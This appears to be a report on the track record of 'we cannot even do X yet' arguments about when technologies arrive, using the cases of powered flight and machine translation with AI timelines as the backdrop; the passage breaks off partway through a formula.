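# The record of "we cannot even do X yet" arguments about when technologies will arrive

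## The form of the argument and how a past case is scored

People who doubt that a technology will arrive soon often argue that we cannot even do X yet, so Y must be a long way off, where X is something simpler than Y or something that has to come first. The astronomer Simon Newcomb reasoned this way about flying machines, and the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel did so about machine translation. Today the argument turns up mostly in disputes about artificial intelligence (AI). Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who was then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave a well-known version in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. He compared worrying about evil superintelligence today to worrying about overpopulation on Mars when "we haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

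In this report, the "named obstacle" is the unsolved problem, X, and the "target" is the technology or capability, Y, whose arrival is in dispute. Sceptics have made "we cannot even do X yet" arguments for more than a century, and many of them named their obstacle in print, with a date. So we can check how long the obstacles lasted and whether the targets arrived afterwards. This takes some preparation, because one sentence can express two quite different arguments and old forecasts are hard to mark right or wrong.

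### The steps

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Nobody has done X.
2. Y needs X, or else X is easier than Y.
3. X will take a long time.
4. So Y is a long way off.

Step 1 is usually true and easy to check. The problems are in steps 2 and 3, and step 3 often goes unstated. Ng, for example, states step 1 and hints at step 2 (a planet nobody has reached cannot be crowded), but he does not estimate how long a landing would take. The listener supplies that estimate from a general sense that Mars is far away.

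The "or" in Step 2 joins two different arguments. The first treats the obstacle as a prerequisite. A neighbour might say, "The builders haven't even poured the foundations, so the family won't be in by Christmas." The house needs foundations before anyone can live in it. The second treats the obstacle as a yardstick. Someone might say of a cousin, "He can't even boil an egg, so he won't be cooking the wedding dinner." The dinner doesn't require a boiled egg, but boiling one is a measure of the cousin's cooking.

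Different facts would defeat the two arguments. To defeat the one about the neighbour, someone would have to find a way to build the house without poured foundations, perhaps on steel piles. For the one about the egg, it is enough to show that the cousin learned to cook by roasting meat and never bothered with eggs.

### What the word "even" adds

The word "even" fits both arguments equally well, which is a large part of why people confuse them. Giannakidou (2007), in the linguistics study *The landscape of EVEN*, starts with a pair of sentences that show what the word does. "The Dean invited even Bill" asserts only that the Dean invited Bill, but a listener also infers that Bill was about the least likely guest. In the negative version, "The Dean didn't invite even Bill", the ranking is reversed, so Bill seems about the most likely guest, and the listener infers that the Dean left out others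 too. Linguists disagree about whether English has two different words "even" or one that applies to the whole negated sentence, but the resulting reading is the same.

A speaker who says "we cannot even do X" asserts that X is undone and takes for granted that X is the most likely item on some list. A listener who checks the assertion and finds it true can easily accept the ranking too, though the speaker has given no argument for it.

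Giannakidou also argues that likelihood is not the only scale involved. Greek has a separate word, *esto*, whose scale depends on the context, while the difference is less clear in English. The two arguments also use different scales. Ng ranks events by their order in time (people land, then settle, then crowd the place), and the remark about the egg ranks dishes by difficulty. A prerequisite for Y always suits the word "even", because it is at least as likely as Y. But many things are likelier than Y without being prerequisites for it.

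The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, used both readings within a few months in 2026. He is a prominent critic of large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text, such as those behind chatbots), which he considers essentially a dead end. In April he made a prerequisite claim, telling an audience that human-like intelligence requires "world models", systems that predict how an imagined action would change the present state of the world, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). At a summit in Paris that July, he gave what look like yardsticks, saying that there were still no Level 5 cars (cars that drive themselves anywhere, in any conditions), no domestic robots, and no machine that could do what a house cat can, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

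How much a missing ability should count depends on the target. If the target is a machine that can do everything a person can, then by definition it must be able to get around a kitchen. If the target is narrower, such as an AI that does the desk work of a scientist, matching a cat's abilities is only a measure of progress, and a doubtful one. LeCun holds that the tasks people find trivial are the hardest for machines. If he is right, AI could do the desk work well before it can match a cat.

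### The part that is valid

The prerequisite reading has a core that no one can argue with. If Y needs X, then for any date t:

P(Y by t) ≤ P(X by t)

If Y needs X, every possible future in which Y has arrived by date t is also one in which X has, so Y cannot be more likely than X to arrive by then. Someone who gives X a 20% chance by 2036, and who agrees that Y needs X, cannot give Y 35% by 2036, however fast other technologies advance. Checking this catches real mistakes, because enthusiasts sometimes forecast a target without considering how likely its prerequisites are.

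But the upper bound on the probability of Y is only as low as the estimate for X. Nobody has done X yet, but that makes its probability zero only for today. If X has a 90% chance of being done by 2036, the probability of Y by then could be as high as 90%, so the bound rules out very little. Step 3 therefore needs separate evidence of how soon X will be done.

The other unknown is what else is missing. For a true prerequisite,

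P(Y by t) = P(X by t) × P(Y by t, given X by t)

and the second factor can be anything from nearly 1, when X was the last missing piece, to nearly 0, when X was one of many. A sceptic can therefore be badly wrong about the obstacle and still right about the target.

All of this holds only if Y really needs X. Suppose again that X has a 20% chance of being done by a given date, and that Y has a 50% chance if X is done. That gives Y a 10% chance. If engineers also have a 25% chance of reaching Y by some other route when X is not done, that adds 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, and Y's chance rises to 30%, above the supposed ceiling of 20%. If X is only a yardstick, there is no such ceiling. Someone may still judge X likelier than Y at every date and write down the same inequality, but it is then an opinion about difficulty. If X is still undone by the date, Y is impossible by then if X is a true prerequisite.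 If X is a yardstick, Y is less likely, by an amount that depends on how closely the two tasks are related.

### Several obstacles at once

Some sceptics list several obstacles and multiply the probabilities of overcoming each one. The most careful example is probably *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which estimates the chance of widely deployed AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. It lists ten things that have to go right by 2043, including inventing suitable algorithms (60%), finding a way for the systems to learn faster than humans (40%), getting running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person (16%) and building cheap, capable robots (60%). The product of all ten probabilities is 0.4%.

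No single obstacle matters much to that figure. If the hardest step, the running costs, were certain to succeed, the total would rise only to 2.5%. The estimate is low mainly because the list of steps is long. The paper acknowledges that a framework of this sort "is almost fated to produce low odds". It considers two possible errors and concludes that it makes neither. One is overlooking parallel routes to the target. The other is using ordinary probabilities where the calculation calls for conditional ones, meaning the chance of each step given that the earlier steps have succeeded. The paper does condition its estimates in this way. In a world on track for such AI, it expects much faster construction of chip factories, which raises the odds, but also more war and more regulation, which lower them.

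The essay *multiple stage fallacy* is much more critical of the method. Its main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March Trump had passed four. At 50% for each of the remaining two, his chance would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%. The essay accepts that a low figure may have been reasonable at the outset. It argues that Silver went wrong on the later stages, because a candidate who passes the first four is evidently stronger than Silver had supposed and so more likely to pass the last two. The same holds for technologies, since a tool that overcomes the first obstacle may well help with the second, and it is hard to allow for a tool that nobody has seen.

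Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid when every step is necessary and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The essay quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who concludes that people should never reason this way, which seems too strong. In practice, though, people tend to pick middling probabilities, and a motivated sceptic can always think of another stage.

### Three strengths of claim

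Sceptics also differ in how much they rule out. The strongest claim is that something is impossible in principle, which a single success at any date would refute. The French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that we could never know anything about the chemical make-up of the heavenly bodies. Scientists later proved him wrong by using the spectroscope to identify the elements in stars from their light.

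A weaker claim is that something is impossible with known tools. This can be true and still tell us very little about when it will become possible. Arthur C. Clarke (1962), in *Hazards of Prophecy*, warned that things "impossible with existing or foreseeable techniques" may turn out to be easy after a breakthrough, and that breakthroughs have got people past many obstacles that seemed impossible to overcome. He distinguishes failures of nerve from failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the critic has all the relevant facts but won't accept where they lead. Clarke accuses Newcomb of this. In a failure of imagination, the critic reasons correctly from what is known, but a vital fact is still undiscovered and the critic doesn't admit that there might be one. Clarke's example is Comte, whom he doesn't blame, since no one could have imagined the spectroscope.

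People easily slide from the weaker claim to the stronger. Charles Babbage never finished his mechanical computer, the analytical engine, because nobody in his day could machine the cogs precisely enough. A dozen years after his death in 1871, his biographer granted that the engine was possible in theory and added that it "doubtless will forever remain, a theoretical possibility". Babbage's failure was evidence about the tools of his day, but "forever" covered all future tools, and the biographer had no evidence about those. Electronics vindicated Babbage's principles in the 1940s.

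The third kind of claim is that something will not happen within a stated number of years. LeCun made one at Brown when he said that, at the very best, we might be convinced that we are on a good path, "but not yet at human intelligence — within five years". This claim is more modest than Comte's and far more useful for scoring, because it can be judged true or false in April 2031, provided people can agree on what human intelligence means.

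### Scoring a past case

Clarke turned his examples into a law that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, he is very probably wrong. But Clarke had gone looking for scientists who were wrong. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) describes the same habit among writers on forecasting, where those who think long-range forecasting works list a few prescient forecasts and those who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly.

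When he tried to do better by going through old forecasts systematically, he found most of them difficult to judge. One from 1964 expected a central data store "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. "There are no domestic robots" is similarly hard to judge, because many homes have a robot vacuum cleaner and the claim doesn't specify whether that counts.

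*The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky 2022) is a precedent for scoring such material anyway. Karnofsky commissioned the research group Arb to collect every prediction it could find in 475 files of non-fiction by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Clarke. Arb judged whether each prediction had come true and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). Asimov and Clarke got about half right, and Heinlein got closer to 35%. The difficulty ratings were less reliable. One of Clarke's predictions dropped to a 3 after Karnofsky had drafted his article, and Karnofsky disagreed with the new score.

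Dates leave less room for that kind of dispute, so the rule for scoring "cannot even do X" arguments uses them. An obstacle's standing time is the number of years from a dated statement in which a sceptic names it to the first demonstration, meaning the first public success at the task as the sceptic described it. The count starts with the statement, even if the problem is centuries old, because the rule tests the sceptic's forecast. Dependable everyday use may come much later and is required only if the sceptic asked for it, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do when they require wide deployment at human cost.

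An obstacle counts as falling quickly if it was overcome within ten years, and slowly otherwise. Muehlhauser calls forecasts long-range starting at ten years, and that is also about the shortest time "a long way off" can mean. The cutoff is still arbitrary, so the record should also give the number of years. Two other outcomes have no final standing time. An obstacle is bypassed if people reached the target by another route and never overcame the obstacle as described. It is still open if nobody has overcome it yet, and its standing time so far is then only a minimum.

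Two more entries are recorded separately from these, one for whether the target followed and one for whether the stated years passed without the thing the sceptic had ruled out. Separating them is fairer to sceptics, because someone who says "not within five years" about an obstacle that falls in the seventh has made a correct forecast, even though the obstacle fell quickly. A sceptic who gives no number of years, like Ng in his remark about Mars, gets no credit or blame on the second entry.

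The full record of each case fits in one sentence. For example, LeCun named world models as a prerequisite for human-level AI in a lecture on April 1, 2026; world models are still an open problem, human-level AI has not arrived, and his stated five-year horizon runs to April 2031.

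## Flight: an obstacle that did not have to be overcome

The sceptics of flight gave detailed reasons, often with figures, so a reader can find the step where each argument failed. In 1888 Joseph LeConte, a geologist at the University of California, argued from the weights of animals. He said that no flying animal weighed much more than 50 pounds, even after ages of evolution, and that an animal's body was a far more efficient machine than anything an engineer could hope to build. A flying machine with its engine, fuel and operator would weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds. LeConte concluded that such a machine was "physically impossible", but he retracted those words in 1894.

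The step about efficiency is the weak one. Muscle suits a wing that has to flap and twist, but it can be very heavy for the power it produces. The engineer Octave Chanute noted in Popular Science Monthly (1904) that the men who turned the screws of a French balloon in 1872 weighed about 2,000 pounds per horsepower. The steam engine in the French inventor Clément Ader's 1897 flying machine weighed about 7 pounds per horsepower. Birds certainly produce more power for their weight than men cranking a shaft, but the weight of the heaviest bird doesn't limit what an engine can do.

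### Newcomb's new metal

In *Is the Airship Coming?* (*McClure's Magazine*, September 1901), Newcomb argued from the strength of materials that a machine able to carry even one man about at will would require "some new metal or some new force". He wrote that a sheet of the metal twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would have to be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton, and that the metal would have to be strong enough to make a powerful engine of little weight. Aluminium comes close to meeting the weight limit, since a sheet of that size weighs slightly over a ton, but it would be nowhere near as stiff as a board.

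This argument treats an obstacle as a prerequisite. Newcomb also predicted that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Only then, he thought, could anyone see whether a slightly larger one was possible. Even his premise that nobody had yet built a small flyer was wrong, though that part of such arguments is usually safe. Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown a steam-driven model with a 14-foot wingspan on May 6, 1896. It covered about 3,000 feet and came down gently on the Potomac River, according to the foreword to Orville Wright's *How We Made the First Flight*.

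### Doubling the machine

Newcomb expected the smallest machine to fly first for a geometrical reason, which he gave in 1901 and again in an October 1903 article that he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). An exact copy of a flying machine at twice the scale has eight times the weight, because weight increases with volume, but only four times the wing area. Each square foot of wing therefore has to hold up twice the load. He imagined a machine small enough for a watch-case that could carry a button, and asked how many times it could be enlarged in this way before it failed to lift itself.

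The geometry is correct, but wing area is only one of the things that determine lift. The full expression is:

L = ½ρv²SC_L

Here ρ is the density of the air, v the machine's speed through it, S the wing area, and C_L a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. In level flight, lift has to equal weight. If the weight is multiplied by 8 and S by 4, v² has to double, so the speed has to be multiplied by the square root of 2, or about 1.41.

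The engine must supply power equal to drag times speed. If the larger machine has the same ratio of lift to drag, its drag, like its weight, is 8 times as great, and it needs 8 × 1.41, or about 11.3, times as much power.

| Quantity | Dimensions doubled | Dimensions multiplied by k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 8 | k³ |
| Wing area | 4 | k² |
| Speed needed | 1.41 | √k |
| Power needed | 11.3 | k³·⁵ |
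| Power needed per pound | 1.41 | √k |

So the doubled machine can fly if it goes faster and has 1.41 times as much engine power per pound of total weight. Leaving speed out matters more with each doubling. Nine doublings turn a one-inch wing into one of about 43 feet, close to the span of the Wrights' 1903 machine. At the original's speed, the larger machine would have only 1/512 as much lift per pound. To stay up, it would have to fly about 23 times as fast, so a toy that flew at 2 miles an hour would become an aircraft that needed about 45.

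Earlier in the 1903 article, Newcomb explains that a plane at almost any slight angle can bear any required weight if it moves fast enough, and he calls finding that speed "the whole problem". But he leaves speed out of the calculation when he doubles the machine. Experimenters had worked out in the seventeenth century that the force of a flow rises with the square of its velocity, according to *The Achievement of Flight*, a chapter in a NASA history of aerodynamics. Newcomb used this rule in his 1901 article for the air resistance of a balloon.

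The part of LeConte's argument that still holds is that, for any given kind of engine, there is a size beyond which a given design cannot fly. He expected a steam engine doubled in length to give between four and eight times the horsepower, well short of the 11.3 times needed. But this limit rises quickly as engines improve. The power needed per pound grows only with the square root of length, so an engine with twice the power per pound allows four times the length and 64 times the weight. On those assumptions, LeConte's limit of 50 pounds becomes 3,200.

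Engines were rapidly getting lighter for their power. Chanute gave the figures when he introduced Wilbur Wright's lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901) to a society of engineers in Chicago, in the same month as Newcomb's *McClure's* article. Fifteen years earlier, the lightest steam engines had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. By 1901 some steam engines weighed 10 pounds per horsepower, and gas engines weighed 12½ to 15. A 12-horsepower engine would have weighed 720 pounds at the old figure, nearly as much as the Wrights' whole machine with its pilot, but only 180 pounds at 15 pounds per horsepower.

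Scaling up also causes a second problem, which flying faster does not solve. Doubling every dimension of a machine gives each strut four times the cross-section but eight times the weight to bear, so the stress in it doubles. Newcomb touched on this when he observed that thinning the parts to save weight would weaken them. The added stress probably mattered for Langley, whose full-sized machine of 1903 looked to Chanute like an enlargement of the 1896 models and therefore "very frail".

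The telephone inventor Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a builder could change the design to amount to many small machines joined together, instead of enlarging the same model. Newcomb conceded the point in print but asked how anyone would combine the forces, joking about an excursion party carried by hummingbirds. A modest version of Bell's idea already existed in a glider Chanute had built, with one wing above the other, braced like a truss bridge. The Wrights adopted this layout, which gave them a light, rigid wing made of cloth, wood and wire, without any light, rigid sheet of metal.

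### What the Wrights solved

In his Chicago lecture to engineers, Wilbur Wright divided the difficulties of flight into wings, power, and balancing and steering, and said the first two were already solved "to a certain extent". As evidence he cited a machine of 8,000 pounds that had lifted itself and failed only because nobody could balance or steer it. This was evidently the steam-driven machine that the inventor Hiram Maxim tested in 1894. According to Chanute's survey, it had 4,000 square feet of wing and 363 horsepower. At 36 miles an hour the air carried its whole weight, and on the last run it tore up about 100 feet of the guard rail meant to hold it down. So seven years before Newcomb asked for a new metal, a machine made of existing metals had lifted far more than the weight of a man.

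Nobody had learned to control a flying machine. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides, shifting his body to keep his balance, and died after a fall in 1896. The Wrights worked out that he had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. They wanted a machine that they could practise on for hours and balance using its wings. Twisting the wings made one end meet the air at a greater angle than the other, which let the pilot level the machine or turn it, and a movable surface in front pointed it up or down. In their first season, in 1900, they glided for only about two minutes in total, but they found that their controls worked much better than shifting the body.

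The wings needed more work than Wilbur's lecture suggested. According to Lilienthal's tables, the 1900 glider should have carried a man at an angle of 3 degrees in a wind of about 21 miles an hour, but it needed nearly 20 degrees even in a 25-mile wind. The brothers later spent months in the laboratory making their own tables of air pressure, and the 1902 glider confirmed them. By then the brothers could calculate how much thrust a powered machine would need.

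Propellers were harder than the Wright brothers expected. They had planned to borrow the theory of ships' screws, but Orville Wright recalls that the formulas in the library books were all rules of thumb that could not be adapted to air. So they treated a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral and tried to calculate its effect. They argued about it for a couple of months, sometimes so hard that each ended up defending the other's original position.

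The engine was the least remarkable part. The Wright brothers asked motor builders for 8 horsepower at no more than 200 pounds, or 25 pounds per horsepower. Ader's steam engine had easily beaten that ratio. Most firms were too busy, so the brothers designed a four-cylinder petrol engine, and their mechanic, Charles Taylor, did the machine work. They had it on the test block six weeks after starting the design. The finished engine weighed 179 pounds and gave 16 horsepower for a few seconds, falling to 12 within a minute. The extra power let them raise the combined weight of the machine and pilot from an estimated 550 pounds to 750 or more.

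The Wrights' wings and propellers let them fly with less than half the power per pound that Ader had used, so an ordinary engine was enough. Maxim's machine had one horsepower for every 22 pounds of total weight, Ader's had one for every 27, and the Wrights' 750-pound machine had one for every 62.

On December 17, 1903, at Kitty Hawk in North Carolina, Orville Wright flew 120 feet in 12 seconds. Wilbur's flight at noon, the fourth and last of the day, covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. In September 1901, Newcomb had named a new metal and a new force as prerequisites for flight. Nobody ever found either, but a man-carrying machine flew two years and three months later, so both count as bypassed. LeConte's obstacle did fall, because the machine that flew was many times heavier than his 50-pound limit, but it had stood for 15 years, which counts as slow.

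Newcomb's score would be the same even if 852 feet were too short to count. His 1903 article did refer to a "practicable machine by which men shall fly long distances", but long flights came within a few years. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) quoted his words against him after a pilot had flown an aircraft made of metal, wood and canvas from St. Louis to New York by way of Chicago.

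### How to stop

Newcomb's article of October 1903 developed a worry he had only touched on in 1901, which was how an aeroplane could stop. An aeroplane stays up by moving, and Newcomb imagined its owner travelling at several hundred feet per second and asked, "How is he ever going to stop?" If the owner slowed down he would begin to fall, and if he stopped he would drop as "a dead mass". Newcomb thought no inventor had yet put a workable answer on paper, and he judged the difficulty insurmountable. Part of his evidence was that Maxim had never followed up his experiment.

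Wilbur Wright had published an answer two years earlier, in a lecture reporting that in 1900 the brothers had landed their glider at more than 20 miles an hour, lying flat on it, without harm to the machine or the pilot. An aeroplane whose engine has stopped is a glider, so this experience also answered Newcomb's other fear, that any breakdown in the air must be fatal. By 1903 the brothers had made thousands of glides without an accident. They fitted the powered machine with skids like sled runners and flew it into a strong wind. On the first flight it moved through the air at about 45 feet per second but over the ground at only 10, or about 7 miles an hour.

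This obstacle lasted eight weeks after Newcomb's article if only powered machines count. If gliders count, it had already been overcome when he named it. The danger was still real. The English engineer Percy Pilcher was killed in a glider crash in 1899, and the Wrights' longest flight of 1903 ended when the machine pitched into the ground and broke the frame of its front rudder.

### Ten million years, fifty years

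Newcomb wrote just after Langley's full-sized, piloted machine failed on October 7, 1903. Two days after the failure, and 69 days before the Wrights flew, *The New York Times* called it a "ridiculous fiasco". The editorial, which IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly for a Million Years* quotes, based its forecast on birds. If a bird with rudimentary wings needed a thousand years to become a good flyer, and one with no wings needed ten thousand, then mathematicians and mechanics might produce a flying machine in one to ten million years.

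The tone is mocking, and the newspaper may not have meant the figure as a serious forecast. The comparison fails anyway, because natural selection has no goal, while an engineer who wants to fly can test a wing one week and change it the next. Langley failed again on December 8. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) recounts that the *Times* then advised him to stop wasting his time and money on airships. That editorial appeared on December 10, a week before the flights at Kitty Hawk.

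Wilbur Wright's own pessimism is more instructive, since he knew more about the problem than almost anyone. Accepting a medal from the Aéro-Club de France on November 5, 1908, he said that in 1901 he had told Orville "that men would not fly for 50 years". *Great Aviation Quotes* traces the words to that speech. Other versions circulate, including one that changes fifty years to a thousand, but the speech is Wilbur's own public account. Even so, he was recalling a remark from seven years earlier and telling a good story at his own expense.

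Wilbur Wright's 1901 remark that people would not fly for fifty years is hard to reconcile with his Chicago lecture that year, in which he said that balance and steering were all that engineers still had to solve before the age of flying machines. Perhaps his mood changed between the two, or perhaps he thought that one remaining problem could take fifty years. Either way, he knew exactly what was missing but not how long it would take, and he made the prediction only two years before he and his brother succeeded.

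### Where the sceptics had a point

Langley was a distinguished scientist whose models had flown, but his full-sized machine failed twice. Maxim and Ader had each spent about $100,000 and failed as well. In the autumn of 1903, it was sensible to think flight less likely because of this record.

Chanute blamed Langley's two failures on the launching gear and thought they did not prove the machine worthless. In 1914 the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss got Langley's machine off the water, but none of the flights lasted more than a few seconds, according to *The Wright Smithsonian Controversy*. More importantly, Chanute believed that Maxim, Ader and Langley had all neglected stability and built powered machines before anyone had learned to handle one in the air. Three failures with the same cause are weaker evidence than three with different causes, and they are little reason to doubt a team that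 avoided the mistake.

Newcomb's doubts about passenger airships (balloons with engines) were more accurate. In 1901 he estimated that an airship would need a thousand times the bulk of a train carrying the same load and would meet a hundred times the resistance. He accepted that inventors might learn to steer one, but did not expect it to carry passengers and freight under ordinary conditions. Chanute, who believed in aeroplanes, agreed that airships were "not to be thought of" as commercial carriers. German airships later carried passengers, even across the Atlantic, but the service ended after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, and airships never became an ordinary means of transport.

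Even so, Newcomb was wrong to rank the airship above the airplane. In 1903 he advised anyone hoping to travel by air using existing knowledge to look to the airship, because a floating vessel gains from being larger. He also wrote that even with a new metal, a flying machine could at most carry its owner. In 1909 Orville Wright flew for an hour with a passenger for the US Army.

Newcomb was more careful than his reputation suggests. The line most often used against him calls heavier-than-air flight "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible". Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* lists it as always quoted without a source, and it may have spread because people enjoy a sceptic who was wrong. In his articles, he ruled out flight with known materials and forces but allowed that the twentieth century might discover others. Readers took away the stronger claim. *They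 Wouldn't Believe* gives his article as one reason Americans dismissed the first reports from Kitty Hawk, since an eminent scientist had just explained why flight was impossible.

### Do past wonders count?

Newcomb expected critics to answer that science had already achieved so many astonishing things that it would achieve flight too. He replied that "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible" is a poor inference when people have long sought a particular wonder and never found it. His logic was right, since the invention of the telegraph is not evidence that people can build a flying machine. He compared flight to squaring the circle (constructing a square equal in area to a given circle), which mathematicians attempted for thousands of years before proving it impossible.

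Unlike squaring the circle, flight had a working example in birds. Newcomb objected, fairly, that a bird does not have to carry a 150-pound man, but that makes the problem one of size, and so of engine power. In a deposition that Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers* reproduces, Wilbur recalled that people used human flight as "the standard of impossibility". He and Orville took hope from the thousands of very different kinds of animal that could fly, whereas LeConte had noticed only how small those animals were.

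The long history of failure was also weaker evidence than it appeared. Chanute thought that people had been trying to fly for 4,000 or 5,000 years, but for nearly all of that time they had no engine. George Cayley, an English squire, conceived of an aeroplane with separate systems for lift, control and propulsion in 1799, but he turned to balloons for decades, most likely because steam engines were too heavy. In 1901, the relevant record was of attempts with light engines, which went back only about ten years. In that time, Maxim's machine had broken its guard rail and Langley's steam-driven models had flown successfully.

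Newcomb wrote in 1903 that people almost never solve a problem that defeated their predecessors except by discovering "some agency of which they have had no conception". The rule is plausible, but in 1903 it was a reason to expect flight, because the light engine was such an agency and engineers already had it.

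## Machine translation: a real prerequisite that took decades

Unlike Newcomb's new metal, which nobody ever needed, the obstacle that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel named for machine translation was real, and it held for about sixty years. Bar-Hillel was an insider who started work on the problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 1951. He later reckoned that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world giving it more than half his time.

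In *Machine Translation*, written for engineers, Bar-Hillel (1953) said that fully automatic translation of high accuracy seemed "out of the question in the near future". He said it would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that could improve by learning, or some combination of the two. A plain mechanical dictionary would need only hundreds of millions of bits, but he thought even that was a serious engineering problem. People would therefore have to give up either the accuracy or the full automation. For scientific papers, he favoured having a machine make a rough draft and a human "post-editor" correct it. He expected "substantial achievements" toward this more modest aim within a decade.

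On January 7, 1954, Georgetown University and IBM publicly demonstrated a computer that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English. It had 250 words and six rules of grammar, and its makers had chosen the sentences to fit those limits. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, suggested that machines might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three. Research funding then grew, and Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* that worldwide spending rose from about $10,000 in 1952 to $3 million in 1958.

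### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel visited nearly all the major American research groups in late 1958 and concluded that several were pursuing an unattainable goal, which he called "fully automatic, high quality translation". By high quality he meant the standard of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. Others were much more confident. Erwin Reifler, who led the Seattle group, believed researchers would before long solve the remaining linguistic problems for a number of important languages.

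The argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) takes only a few pages and rests on one deliberately simple example. Little John is looking for his toy box, finds it, and is very happy. The sentence to translate is "The box was in the pen." Suppose that "pen" has just two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. A translator has to choose between them, because hardly any other language will have one word for both. Anyone who knows English picks the enclosure without thinking, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

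Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had set off much of the research, proposed letting the machine use the N words on either side of an ambiguous word. He argued that if N is large enough, the context settles the meaning. Bar-Hillel agreed that this works for intelligent readers, but only because they already know that a toy box is too big for a writing pen and fits easily into a playpen. The story about John never mentions sizes, so a machine without that knowledge could read all of it and still be unable to tell which kind of pen was meant.

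Picking whichever meaning goes with the neighbouring words is not enough either. "Inkstand" suggests the writing kind of pen, which is right for "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrong for "The inkstand was in the pen".

Another reply Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually gave was that the machine could be given the knowledge. He answered that this would mean supplying a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might conceivably do the same, but he knew of no serious proposal for how.

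Up to this point the argument is strong. A program that translates as well as a person has to choose the right meaning of "pen", and the paragraph alone won't tell it which, so the obstacle is a real prerequisite. But the argument ends by treating "nobody has a serious proposal", a remark about research in 1960, as if it ruled out every imaginable program. Bar-Hillel wasn't consistent about how much he was ruling out. His demonstration concludes that the goal is out of the question for "the foreseeable future", but in the main survey he says it shows the goal to be unattainable "altogether". He also already had the missing idea, which was learning. In the same survey he gives his opinion that machines unable to learn would never consistently produce high-quality translations, which leaves open what machines that can learn might do.

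He had no idea how often such sentences occur, and he was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none. But as long as they turn up sometimes, someone has to check the output.

The demonstration closes with a warning about how people measure progress. A twenty-word Russian sentence in which a dozen or so words have more than one possible English rendering can allow tens of thousands of combinations. If a program settles all but four of those words and leaves three renderings for each, 81 combinations remain. The program has eliminated more than 99% of the combinations and looks nearly finished, but about a third of the ambiguous words are still undecided, and those are the hard ones. Bar-Hillel compared this to what other researchers had called the "80% fallacy", the belief that the last fifth of a job will take a quarter of the effort already spent. He expected it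 to take many times that effort, with a few per cent "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

### ALPAC and the dead end

The American agencies that paid for the research soon lost patience. In November 1966 their Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. The committee saw no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation and recommended machine aids for human translators, much as Bar-Hillel had. American funding then shrank and stayed low for years.

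ALPAC's case was weaker on whether machine translation could be useful, which is an easier target than matching a human translator. The director of Russian translation at Oak Ridge, an American research laboratory, reported that scientists there readily understood Russian articles even in crude translations. His experience appears in a 1971 report for the US Air Force by Lehmann and Stachowitz, *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, which drew on 20 expert consultants. Lehmann and Stachowitz concluded that "quality translations can be achieved in the near future". They thought computers and programming had improved so much that the essential remaining problem was language, but language is the main difficulty in translation.

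Bar-Hillel attended one of the study's conferences and was far less hopeful. That same year he wrote in *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation* that the ideal of matching a good human translator "has led to a dead end" and that the field was roughly back where it had started 19 years before. To understand a text fully, he now argued, a machine would also have to take account of who wrote it, for whom, and what the writer expected readers to know. Nobody had an adequate theory of such things, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would soon.

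He did take one thing back, saying he had used "high quality" in "a much too absolute sense". A translation that suits one user may be no good to another, or to the same user on a different day. This is sensible, but it doesn't affect whether his 1960 forecast was right, because he had stated his standard clearly enough then to test.

### Knowledge without an encyclopedia

The knowledge eventually came from text that people had written for other purposes. Around 1990 a group at IBM put aside hand-written grammar rules and trained a system on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Given a French sentence f, it looked for the English sentence e that makes this product largest:

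P(e) × P(f | e)

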